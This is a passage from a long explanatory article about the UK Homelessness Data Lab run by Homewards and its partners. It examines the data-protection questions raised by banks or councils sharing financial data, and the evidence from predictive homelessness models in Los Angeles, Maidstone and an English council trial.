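The data behind the map is more sensitive. It includes how often an account is overdrawn and whether its holder seems to be living beyond their means. Smart Data Foundry's *Economic Wellbeing* (2026) lists the Scottish version as a controlled dataset, which researchers can use only in a secure environment and with ethics approval. Smart Data Foundry's June presentation, *Building the UK's smart data for good ecosystem* (2026), names homelessness as one of the themes the organisation wants the data to serve.

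At the Lab's launch, Zahra Bahrololoumi, who runs Salesforce in the UK and Ireland, promised a series of very short experiments with "years and years’ worth of anonymised data" about people who had sought help with homelessness (The Royal Foundation's *Prince William joins tech leaders at London Tech Week* (2026)). She did not identify the source, but it may be Homeless Link, the membership body for homelessness services in England. In an undated case study, Salesforce describes a data lab that Homeless Link had already built from about 200,000 anonymised case records.

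Such records can show what people who became homeless had in common, but predicting homelessness also requires records of similar people who kept their homes. The partners cannot use anonymised records to contact people at risk, so they would eventually have to apply any pattern they found to data about identifiable people. Most of the privacy risk comes at that point, so the use of anonymised data in the first experiments offers little reassurance.

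### Where AI comes in

Much of the Lab's work may not involve AI. The Explorer's benefits measure is a percentage, and a council analyst could compare service records with ordinary statistics. The three councils might use machine learning, in which software finds patterns itself, but their plans do not specify it. In the remarks quoted from the launch, Prince William spoke of "the data and the technology", but Channels TV credited him with a claim about AI in its headline, *UK Homelessness ‘Preventable’ With AI Says, Prince Williams* (2026).

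The one definite use of AI is paperwork. Salesforce is to deploy AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, alongside Homeless Link. TechRadar's *Prince William's Homewards programme wants to use big data and AI* (2026) reports that the agents will take on administrative work so that frontline staff can spend more time with people who are struggling.

Neither organisation has published a list of the agents' tasks. According to TechTarget, Salesforce's general product for charities can look up a client's data, summarise past contacts and flag referrals. If Homeless Link used something similar, a support worker meeting a client for the first time could read a short summary instead of 40 pages of notes, but would still decide what help to offer.

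The agents could make the same kinds of mistake as Justice Transcribe, such as leaving an important fact out of a summary. It is unclear whether they could send referrals without a person checking them, which would be riskier. The partners do not appear to have published figures on accuracy or time saved.

Homeless Link already has the customers for such a tool. Its case management system, In-Form, which runs on Salesforce software, has 8,500 users at 75 charities, according to the Salesforce case study. But Homeless Link represents services in England, so it is unclear whether the agents would reach Aberdeen, Newport or Northern Ireland.

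### Councils and government

Councils matter more to the Lab than any of its well-known corporate members. They hold records of council tax debt, housing benefit and social care, and they have legal duties to people who are homeless or about to be. If an analysis identifies a family at risk of homelessness, the council is usually the body that can reschedule a debt, make a grant or find another home.

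The housing ministry takes part in the lab, but its tasks and any funding it provides are not public. Homelessness policy is devolved, so the ministry has no power over it in Aberdeen, Newport or Northern Ireland.

Councils can also cause the homelessness they are trying to predict, for example by pursuing council tax debts aggressively. The Centre for Homelessness Impact recommends using combined public records as an early warning system. In the same proposals, it urges public bodies to consider whether people can afford to pay before escalating a debt. A council that followed only the first recommendation might identify a family as at risk and still send bailiffs to collect its debt.

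### The safeguards so far

Homewards' *The Homelessness Data Lab* promises to use data "ethically and responsibly" and to involve people who have been homeless in designing, delivering and evaluating every project. Aberdeen has the most concrete plan for involving them. The city plans to set up a panel of people with experience of homelessness, with training and fair pay, and Homewards will record which services or policies change as a result. However, the panel will advise on the Aberdeen programme in general and has no stated power to stop a data project.

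Homewards does not appear to have published rules for the Lab on any of the following:

- **Consent:** whether people can refuse to have their records analysed.
- **Purpose:** whether a council could reuse the results to collect debts or investigate benefit fraud.
- **Retention:** how long anyone keeps a risk score or a list of names.
- **Bias:** how the partners will check whether a system overlooks some groups or singles them out.
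- **Oversight:** who can stop a project, and where people can complain.

The partners may have such rules in private contracts or impact assessments, which a resident of Lambeth cannot look up. Freedom of information law covers the councils but not the Royal Foundation, so a resident could ask the councils for the impact assessment and the contract with Social Data Analytics.

A similar trial in England has been more open. In the Centre for Homelessness Impact's *Using data to prevent homelessness*, councils use debt, benefit and social work records to choose which residents to phone with an offer of help. The government's published privacy notice, *Homelessness and rough sleeping using data to prevent homelessness privacy notice*, explains what information the researchers collect about the results and promises that Verian, the company that interviews participants, will not share its recordings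 with the other organisations in the trial.

That notice treats the recordings as non-personal data because they do not "directly identify" anyone, but UK law also covers information that identifies people indirectly. Someone describing their debts and family in their own voice could easily be recognised.

### Before a bank could tell a council

William told businesses at the launch that data from banking apps and phones could reveal problems before people became homeless. Technology Magazine reported that the technology leaders there promised to explore what their companies could contribute. None of the partners has announced a plan to pass customers' names to a council, and the law would make doing so difficult.

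Suppose a bank sees that a customer's wages have stopped and her rent payment has bounced. It wants to tell the council, which could offer help before her landlord evicts her. Sharing this information raises several questions under data protection law.

1. **Is the new purpose allowed?** The bank collected the data to run her account. It must show that warning the council is compatible with that purpose, unless she agrees or a specific legal rule permits it.
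2. **What is the legal basis?** Her consent would be the clearest, but it must be a free choice, separate from the terms of the account, and she must be able to withdraw it. Without consent, the bank could argue that it has a legitimate interest in preventing homelessness. It would then have to weigh that interest against hers, and many customers would not expect their bank to report them to the council.
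3. **Is it necessary?** If the bank could get her the same help by sending her a message, it would struggle to justify sending her details to somebody else.
4. **Does the data reveal anything especially sensitive?** Payments can expose a person's health, religion or trade union membership. The bank and the council would each need an additional legal ground to use such information.
5. **What will she be told?** Both organisations must explain what they are doing. A council that gets her details from a bank must normally tell her within a month.

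The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made some sharing easier. A company can now disclose data without the weighing exercise if a public body asks for it and states that it needs it for a task with a basis in law. The disclosure must still be necessary, and the bank would have to wait for a request. In England, the main duty to prevent homelessness begins when a household is likely to become homeless within 56 days, so a council that wanted warnings six months ahead would have to cite another legal power or duty.

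The same Act's rule for safeguarding vulnerable people covers children, but it covers adults only if they are at risk of harm and cannot protect themselves because they need care and support. Most adults who are behind on their rent would not qualify.

Banks also owe their customers a duty of confidentiality, with limited exceptions. Additional privacy rules tightly restrict what phone companies can do with records of calls and locations. A missed phone bill falls outside those rules, but the company would still have to answer the five questions above.

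Once the council had the woman's details, it would be responsible for them and would need its own legal basis for using them, and probably an impact assessment. If software alone decided whether she got help, the safeguards for automated decisions could apply. The council should also not share the warning with its debt collectors, because customers would then have good reason to hide money problems from their bank.

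A simpler arrangement would avoid most of this. The bank could message the customer, explain what help is available and ask whether she wants an introduction to the council or a charity. It would still have to justify scanning her account for signs of hardship, but it would share nothing unless she agreed. Some people would ignore the message, including some who most needed help, but that seems better than reporting people's finances to the state without their knowledge.

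### Concerns, and the partners' replies

In June, Dan Hughes, a trustee of LandAid, one of the Lab's partners, said it was possible to "throw huge amounts of data" at homelessness but warned that much of the data was about individuals. He wanted the partners to follow best practice and avoid "risking privacy". Channels TV, which carried an AFP report, said the Lab could involve different bodies sharing information about people's finances, benefits and health.

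Bahrololoumi replied to such worries in general terms. The Independent's *Williams hails power of tech to help prevent homelessness* (2026) reported her promise that the Lab would use people's information "appropriately and responsibly". IBTimes UK added that she saw a need for legal and ethical guardrails, which she considered important for people's dignity. She did not explain what the guardrails would be or who would enforce them.

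No privacy group appears to have commented publicly on the Lab, but Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against surveillance, has long opposed a related practice, making banks check benefit claimants' accounts for fraud and error. In 2024 it published a legal opinion in which lawyers warned that plans for these checks would mean monitoring very large numbers of people (Big Brother Watch's *Financial Surveillance Provisions under the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2024)). On its campaign page, *Stop Bank Spying*, the group now claims to have won legal protections for people whom the checks flag.

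The comparison is imperfect, because the Lab is voluntary and aims to help people. But a bank looking for customers at risk of homelessness would also have to examine many accounts to find a few. A customer who had heard about the fraud checks might not trust a call from the council about her finances.

Homelessness charities complain instead that they can't get enough data. According to Computer Weekly, a Centrepoint researcher said in 2024 that the charity had to send freedom of information requests to more than 300 English councils to find out how many young people were homeless. Many of these young people stay on friends' sofas and never appear in the official figures. A system trained on council records could miss them too. Sheffield's plan addresses part of the problem by helping community organisations build shared evidence of hidden homelessness.

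Existing records are also flawed. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025) is based on interviews with 31 staff of one city's homelessness services and about 60 hours of observing 21 staff. It examines how organisational demands, a lack of resources and sometimes clients' resistance affected what staff recorded. If a woman hides a mental health problem because she fears losing her children, the database will show that she doesn't have one.

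### Money, deadlines and results

The partners disclosed no budget, timetable or measures of success for the Lab in June, and they appear to have published none by early December. LandAid called the projects "time-bound" but gave no dates. Homewards has £3 million in seed funding, £500,000 for each location, but this is for the local action plans as a whole. By January, Lambeth had awarded £323,457 of its share to five projects, including digital tools to help people reduce their debts.

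There has been little news of the Lab since its launch. Homewards' description of it was the same on 1 September as on launch day. In an update on Lambeth's progress after three years, Homewards listed better use of data to identify risk as one of the successes, but gave no figures.

The January plans cover 12 months, so the councils should have something to report early in 2027. Some of their targets are undemanding. Lambeth will meet its target if it completes a pilot and recommends next steps, even if the pilot doesn't prevent any families from becoming homeless. Aberdeen's test is better because the council plans to analyse whether its pilot prevented homelessness in the groups it was aimed at.

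Homewards has commissioned the research companies Ipsos UK and Renaisi and the homelessness charity Groundswell to evaluate the whole programme independently. According to Homewards' *Research and evaluation*, the three organisations will study homelessness in the six locations over five years, share what works and survey public attitudes. It is unclear whether they will assess the Lab separately. If they do not, the evaluation may not show whether a fall in homelessness in Sheffield was due to a data project or to the 33 homes that Homewards is trying to provide there.

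Time is also short, since the programme's five years end in mid-2028. According to the Aberdeen and Sheffield plans, Homewards will probably be unable to measure the full effect of its work with young people by then.

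## What earlier systems show about predicting homelessness

Homewards bases the Lab on the argument that homelessness "can be predictable and therefore preventable". At the launch, Bahrololoumi said that "if we can make (homelessness) predictable, we can prevent it", The Royal Foundation reported. Prince William went further and called homelessness "entirely preventable", according to Channels TV.

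Earlier systems give reasonable evidence that software can find people at high risk of homelessness, but much weaker evidence that finding them early prevents it. Even when a prediction is accurate, the help that follows may make no difference. A council may know months ahead that a family will lose its home because the landlord is selling, and still have no affordable flat to offer. Cash can also keep people housed without any prediction, since many people in trouble ask for help themselves.

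### How a model ranks risk

Developers start with old records of people whose later history they know. Luke Arundel's *Can we predict and prevent homelessness?* (2025) gives council tax debt, rent arrears and contact with public services as examples of useful data. The software looks for combinations in these records that were more common among people who later became homeless, then uses them to give each current resident a risk score.

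Arundel, who leads on data at the Centre for Homelessness Impact, cites a Los Angeles study in which the model needed about 50 pieces of information per person to work acceptably and 150 to 200 to work at its best. Many councils could not supply that much data and might do better with simple rules, such as flagging any household with both rent arrears and council tax debt.

Developers test a model on old records that were not used to build it and compare its scores with what happened next. Overall accuracy is a poor measure because homelessness is rare. Suppose a council has 100,000 households, of which 1,000 will become homeless in the next year. Its model correctly flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

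| | Will become homeless | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 9,900 | 10,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 89,100 | 89,300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The model is right about 90% of households, but software that flagged nobody would be right about 99%, because about 1% of households become homeless. Only 7.5% of the households the model flags will become homeless. That is still 7.5 times the average risk, so the flags are useful, but how useful depends on what the council does with them.

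- **Cheap help:** A £10 phone call to every flagged household would cost £107,000. If the calls prevented one in 20 of the 800 cases, the council would pay about £2,700 for each household it kept out of homelessness, which could easily be worthwhile.
- **Costly help:** Giving each flagged household £4,000 would cost £42.8 million. Even if the money prevented half of the 800 cases, each would cost £107,000.
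- **Intrusive contact:** If officers opened a file on every flagged family and asked about its debts and relationships, they would question about 12 families who were going to keep their homes for each one who was not.

The council could offer the £4,000 only to the 1,000 households with the highest scores. If 200 of them were going to become homeless, it would spend £4 million but leave 800 other future cases without the money. It might do better to phone everyone on the long list and offer more to those who turn out to need it.

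A false alarm can still be useful, because a household that will keep its home may need debt advice. In Los Angeles, people on the high-risk list who did not become homeless still had more hospital stays, mental health crises and arrests than average.

### Los Angeles County

The best-documented system is the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit, which the county launched as a pilot in 2021. The California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, built the unit's model from anonymised records that the county links across 11 agencies, covering health, mental health, benefits, arrests, probation and homelessness services. Route Fifty's *Can AI help government prevent homelessness?* (2024) explains that eviction records alone would not be enough because many people become homeless after leaving a friend's sofa, drug treatment or jail.

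County staff contact people on the high-risk list and offer them a case manager for four to six months. The case manager can also pay for things like rent, bills, food or transport. This financial help averages $6,469 per participant, and the whole programme costs a little over $12,000 per household.

California Policy Lab's *The Homelessness Prevention Unit* reports that people on the list become homeless at nearly 3.5 times the rate of the eligible population. But in a test on 2019 data, the model caught fewer than half of the people who later became homeless, compared with 80% for the invented model.

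The list did include people whom the county's other prevention programmes were not reaching. In 2019 it would have contained 10,672 people, only 42 of whom were among the 2,522 in those programmes. The overlap is small partly because the model's rules limit the list to people who have recently used county services and exclude those recently enrolled in homelessness services.

The model also had an advantage that the Lab may not have. *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,620 people whom staff tried to contact in 2022 and early 2023. Benefit records listed nearly three-quarters of them as homeless at some point in the previous five years. Software can use that history to predict that someone will become homeless again. It is harder to predict from a missed phone bill and a visit to the doctor that a family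 will become homeless for the first time.

Only 335 of the 1,620 people (21%) enrolled. Over the next 18 months, 1.8% of those who enrolled entered temporary housing or a street outreach programme, compared with 6.2% of similar people who had not enrolled. The programme's headline figure of a 71% reduction comes from this difference, which amounts to about six people among the 335 instead of the 21 or so expected at the comparison group's rate.

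The gap was much smaller on the broadest measure. Some record of homelessness appeared for 26.6% of those who enrolled and 30.9% of those who did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. The people who enrolled may also have already been at lower risk of homelessness. Blackwell and colleagues point out that someone being evicted may be both harder to reach and more likely to become homeless.

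The researchers also compared people by case manager, whom the unit had assigned more or less at random. People whose case managers enrolled a larger share of people had better outcomes. This is stronger evidence, but those case managers may also have been better at the rest of their job.

A randomised trial began in February 2023. Staff contact one group from the list and leave a similar group alone, so researchers can measure the programme's effect. The results will not be ready before 2027, because the researchers need to enrol about 1,000 people and then follow them for 18 months. By September 2024, a dedicated outreach team and other changes had helped raise the enrolment rate to 35%.

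### Maidstone

Maidstone Borough Council in Kent used predictive software years before the Lab existed. The supplier, Xantura, combined data from 15 council services and outside agencies, including council tax, housing benefit and housing association rent debts. When a household's risk passed a set level, the system alerted a housing officer, who could offer budgeting help, mediation with a landlord or a discretionary payment towards the rent.

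Crisis' *Homelessness prevention by Maidstone Borough Council and xantura* gives the first-year results. The system produced 650 alerts, but the officer had time to try to contact only 260 households. Of those, 0.4% (one household) went on to ask the council for help as homeless, compared with 40% (about 156) of the households the officer did not try to contact.

That difference is too large to credit to the phone calls. The officer tried to contact the 260 households, but some presumably did not answer or did not want help. If those households had been as much at risk as the other group, more than one of them would almost certainly have become homeless. Nobody had assigned households to the groups at random, so the officer may have started with those that were easiest to help, or the council may have recorded the two groups differently.

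Government Transformation's *How predictive analytics reduced homelessness by 40%* credits the system with a large fall in homelessness. The fall came during the Covid pandemic, when the government temporarily stopped most evictions, so it is also weak evidence that the system works.

In December 2025, the UK government included Maidstone as a case study in *A National Plan to End Homelessness* (2025). Maidstone Borough Council welcomed the recognition and reported savings on temporary accommodation between June 2023 and January 2025, but did not give an amount.

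### The English trial

The English trial that uses council records to choose whom to phone is a proper test of this approach. Four councils have taken part: Barking and Dagenham, Newham, Stockport and Test Valley. The Centre for Homelessness Impact runs the trial, the housing ministry pays for it, and Xantura again supplies the software. Centre for Homelessness Impact's *How a predictive model can help end homelessness* (2025) describes how it works:

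1. The council's system replaces names and addresses with codes before the records go to Xantura.
2. Xantura's model picks out about 500 people at risk in each area.
3. The research company Verian splits each list at random into two equal groups.
4. The council matches the codes back to names for one group, and its staff phone those residents to offer support.
5. Verian compares what happens to the two groups. Residents who were not phoned can still ask the council for its usual help.

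In Barking and Dagenham, the model makes predictions up to nine months ahead, well beyond the 56-day limit on an English council's main prevention duty.

Unlike the Maidstone figures, the trial's results should show whether the calls work, though the trial may be too small to detect a modest benefit. *Test and Learn and Systems-wide Evaluation* (Arundel and Binfield, 2025) gives the trial's size as about 1,400 people, or 700 in each group. If the calls reduced the share of people who become homeless from 10% to 8%, there would be 70 cases in the group without calls and 56 in the group with them, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

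The Centre for Homelessness Impact first expected the results in autumn 2025, and Arundel later gave the date as 2026. In May, Verian (2026) referred to the evaluation in the past tense but gave no findings, and none appear to be public as of early December. Until they are, the fairest description of the evidence is "mixed", the word used in Cost of Living's *…here’s how to test whether it will work*, which puts the burden of proof on the companies that sell such tools and the governments that buy them.

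### London's shared data, and the "UK's first" claim

The London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), which works with the capital's councils, built a larger data system, the Strategic Insights Tool, to study how people move between the streets, council housing services and accommodation. It doesn't predict which households will become homeless. According to LOTI's *A global perspective on data and collaboration in homelessness*, all 33 boroughs and nine service providers share data through the tool.

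The tool uses machine learning to work out when records from different organisations describe the same person. An outreach team might have met "Liz Brown" in Camden, while a hostel in Croydon has a file on "Elizabeth Browne" with the same date of birth. If the software links the two correctly, planners can see that she has moved across London and back onto the streets, but if they are different people, the linked record will show a move that never happened.

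The Lab's method was already in use in the UK, although LandAid and the Royal Foundation both call the Lab the country's first Homelessness Data Lab. Watt's *Data analytics helped us prevent 100 households becoming homeless* (2022) described Maidstone as the first council in the country to use data analytics successfully in this way, and London had linked its boroughs' records by early 2025.

An earlier national project also came before the Lab. *Homelessness Data England Project (HDE)*, a notice from the housing ministry (then called DLUHC), describes a research project that links councils' homelessness records with data on benefits, health, schooling and criminal justice. *Accelerating an end to homelessness through better use of data and evidence* (Bishop, 2024) reports that Aberdeen's council and the Northern Ireland Housing Executive, from two Homewards locations, presented their work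 on shared measures of homelessness in 2024.

Even the name is not entirely new, since Homeless Link already had a data lab. The membership does seem to be new, because none of the earlier projects brought large companies, charities and public bodies together across Homewards locations in all four UK nations.

### What helps people keep their homes

The best evidence for prevention comes from programmes that give people cash or help with rent. *Do Homelessness Prevention Programs Work?* (Nautilus, 2023) reports on a study in Santa Clara County, California, that gave the first evidence from a randomised trial that financial assistance helps prevent homelessness. *Program shows cash, compassion prevent homelessness* (Carley, 2026) describes the local programme, a partnership called Destination: Home, as combining targeted help with compassion. California now plans a statewide strategy based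 on the county's work, according to *State homeless prevention plan modeled on Santa Clara County* (Mountain View Voice, 2026).

*Serving Highest Needs* (Klingmann and Gross, 2026) concludes from recent research that temporary financial help for households at risk reduces the number who become homeless. It also describes an assessment tool that a San Francisco Bay Area working group developed to direct help to the people at highest risk. A council could similarly use a questionnaire to prioritise people who ask for help, without searching everyone's records.

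The British evidence on cash is encouraging but limited. Researchers at King's College London gave an unconditional £2,000 to each of 99 young people leaving care in nine areas of England, and compared them with 200 similar care leavers. The Centre for Homelessness Impact's *£2,000 ‘no strings’ cash helps care leavers stay in stable housing* (2026) reports that recipients were 8 percentage points more likely to describe their housing as stable six months later.

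Recipients were also 6.6 percentage points less likely to have been sleeping on other people's sofas, though the gap halved to 3.3 points after a year. With only 99 recipients, an 8-point difference represents about eight people, and chance could explain some of it. Finding these people did not require a predictive model, because councils already know who is leaving their care.

Other kinds of help have done less well or are still being tested. Homefinder UK helps people move to another area. The Centre for Homelessness Impact's *Randomised Controlled Trial of the Homefinder UK Intervention* did not produce the expected result, according to Michael Marshall, a researcher at the University of Sheffield. Some participants complained that few homes were available on the service's website, a problem that earlier warnings would not solve.

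A trial with about 350 participants is testing £4,000 budgets that people spend with a caseworker's help. Another British project combines legal advice with temporary accommodation for non-UK nationals. Legal advice may stop an unlawful eviction or win a tenant more time, but researchers must follow tenants after the case ends to learn whether they still have a home. Family Hubs, which are government-backed family centres, are testing early housing advice in four London boroughs, with findings due in mid-2027, according to the Centre for Homelessness Impact's *Can embedding housing advice within family hubs help prevent homelessness*.

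### How far American results apply in Britain

Most of the stronger research is North American. J-PAL's *Reducing and Preventing Homelessness*, a review of randomised evaluations, covers 40 studies of 18 programmes, all in North America. The basic finding that money can get a household through a short crisis probably applies in Britain too, because people miss rent for much the same reasons in both places.

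The effect may not be the same size in Britain. English councils, unlike most American cities, already have a duty to help people who are close to becoming homeless. A British scheme must improve on the help people would have got anyway, so its extra benefit could be smaller. Rents, benefits and health costs also differ, so the $6,000 figure from Los Angeles does not show how much a family in Newport would need.

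The predictive models are even harder to transfer. Los Angeles has linked records on millions of people since 2010, including health data that British councils do not usually hold. A single council has far fewer past cases for a model to learn from. The Centre for Homelessness Impact also expects the signs of risk to differ between London boroughs and rural areas such as Test Valley, so Homewards could not assume a model from Lambeth would work in Aberdeen.

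### People the data gets wrong

Some people at risk of homelessness barely appear in public records. Full-time students in England are usually exempt from council tax and seldom qualify for housing benefit, so a model that relies on council tax and housing benefit records would have little data on them. In November, Greg Hurst's *Building an evidence base to prevent student homelessness* argued that the government's homelessness strategy overlooks students and called for better data on them.

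The models also learn from incomplete data, because councils record people as homeless only if they ask for help. If a young man sleeps in his car for three months and tells nobody, the data will count him as someone who kept his home. The model may then give low risk scores to people like him. Testing will not reveal the mistake, because the tests use the same records.

Other groups appear in the data too often. Someone who lives in a heavily policed area is more likely to have an arrest record, and the council holds more records on a family on benefits than on an equally indebted family that has never claimed. A model can overestimate these groups' risk of homelessness because there are more records about them.

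In the Los Angeles test, the model missed 56% of the Black people who became homeless, 63% of the white people and 65% of the Hispanic people. The California Policy Lab decided not to correct the difference, because discrimination had long put Black residents at greater risk of homelessness. That is a reasonable choice when people on the list are offered money. But if the county used the same list to investigate parents or look for fraud, Black residents would face more of the scrutiny.

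The English trial's model does not use protected characteristics such as ethnicity and disability, but it can still be biased because an address or benefit record can reveal much of the same information. Researchers need those characteristics to check for unequal results. MHCLG's *Homelessness and rough sleeping* (2024), the housing ministry's privacy notice for the trial, states that Verian will collect them to see whether the support works better for some groups than others. The Lab's partners would need to run a similar check, and to compare both false alarms and missed cases across groups.

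Fear of monitoring could make the gaps worse, because people who distrust officials may hide their problems or refuse to answer the phone. Arundel notes that people are wary of algorithms that lead to sanctions but more positive about those that lead to offers of support.

Maidstone council found that most of its customers assumed it already shared their data between departments. However, the people most afraid of the council are the least likely to have told it they are afraid. A clear limit on how officials may use the data would help, such as the national research project's promise not to use people's information to identify fraud or decide their benefits. People also have to believe the offer is genuine. In Los Angeles, staff found that the programme seemed less like a scam when they called about once a week instead of every three days.
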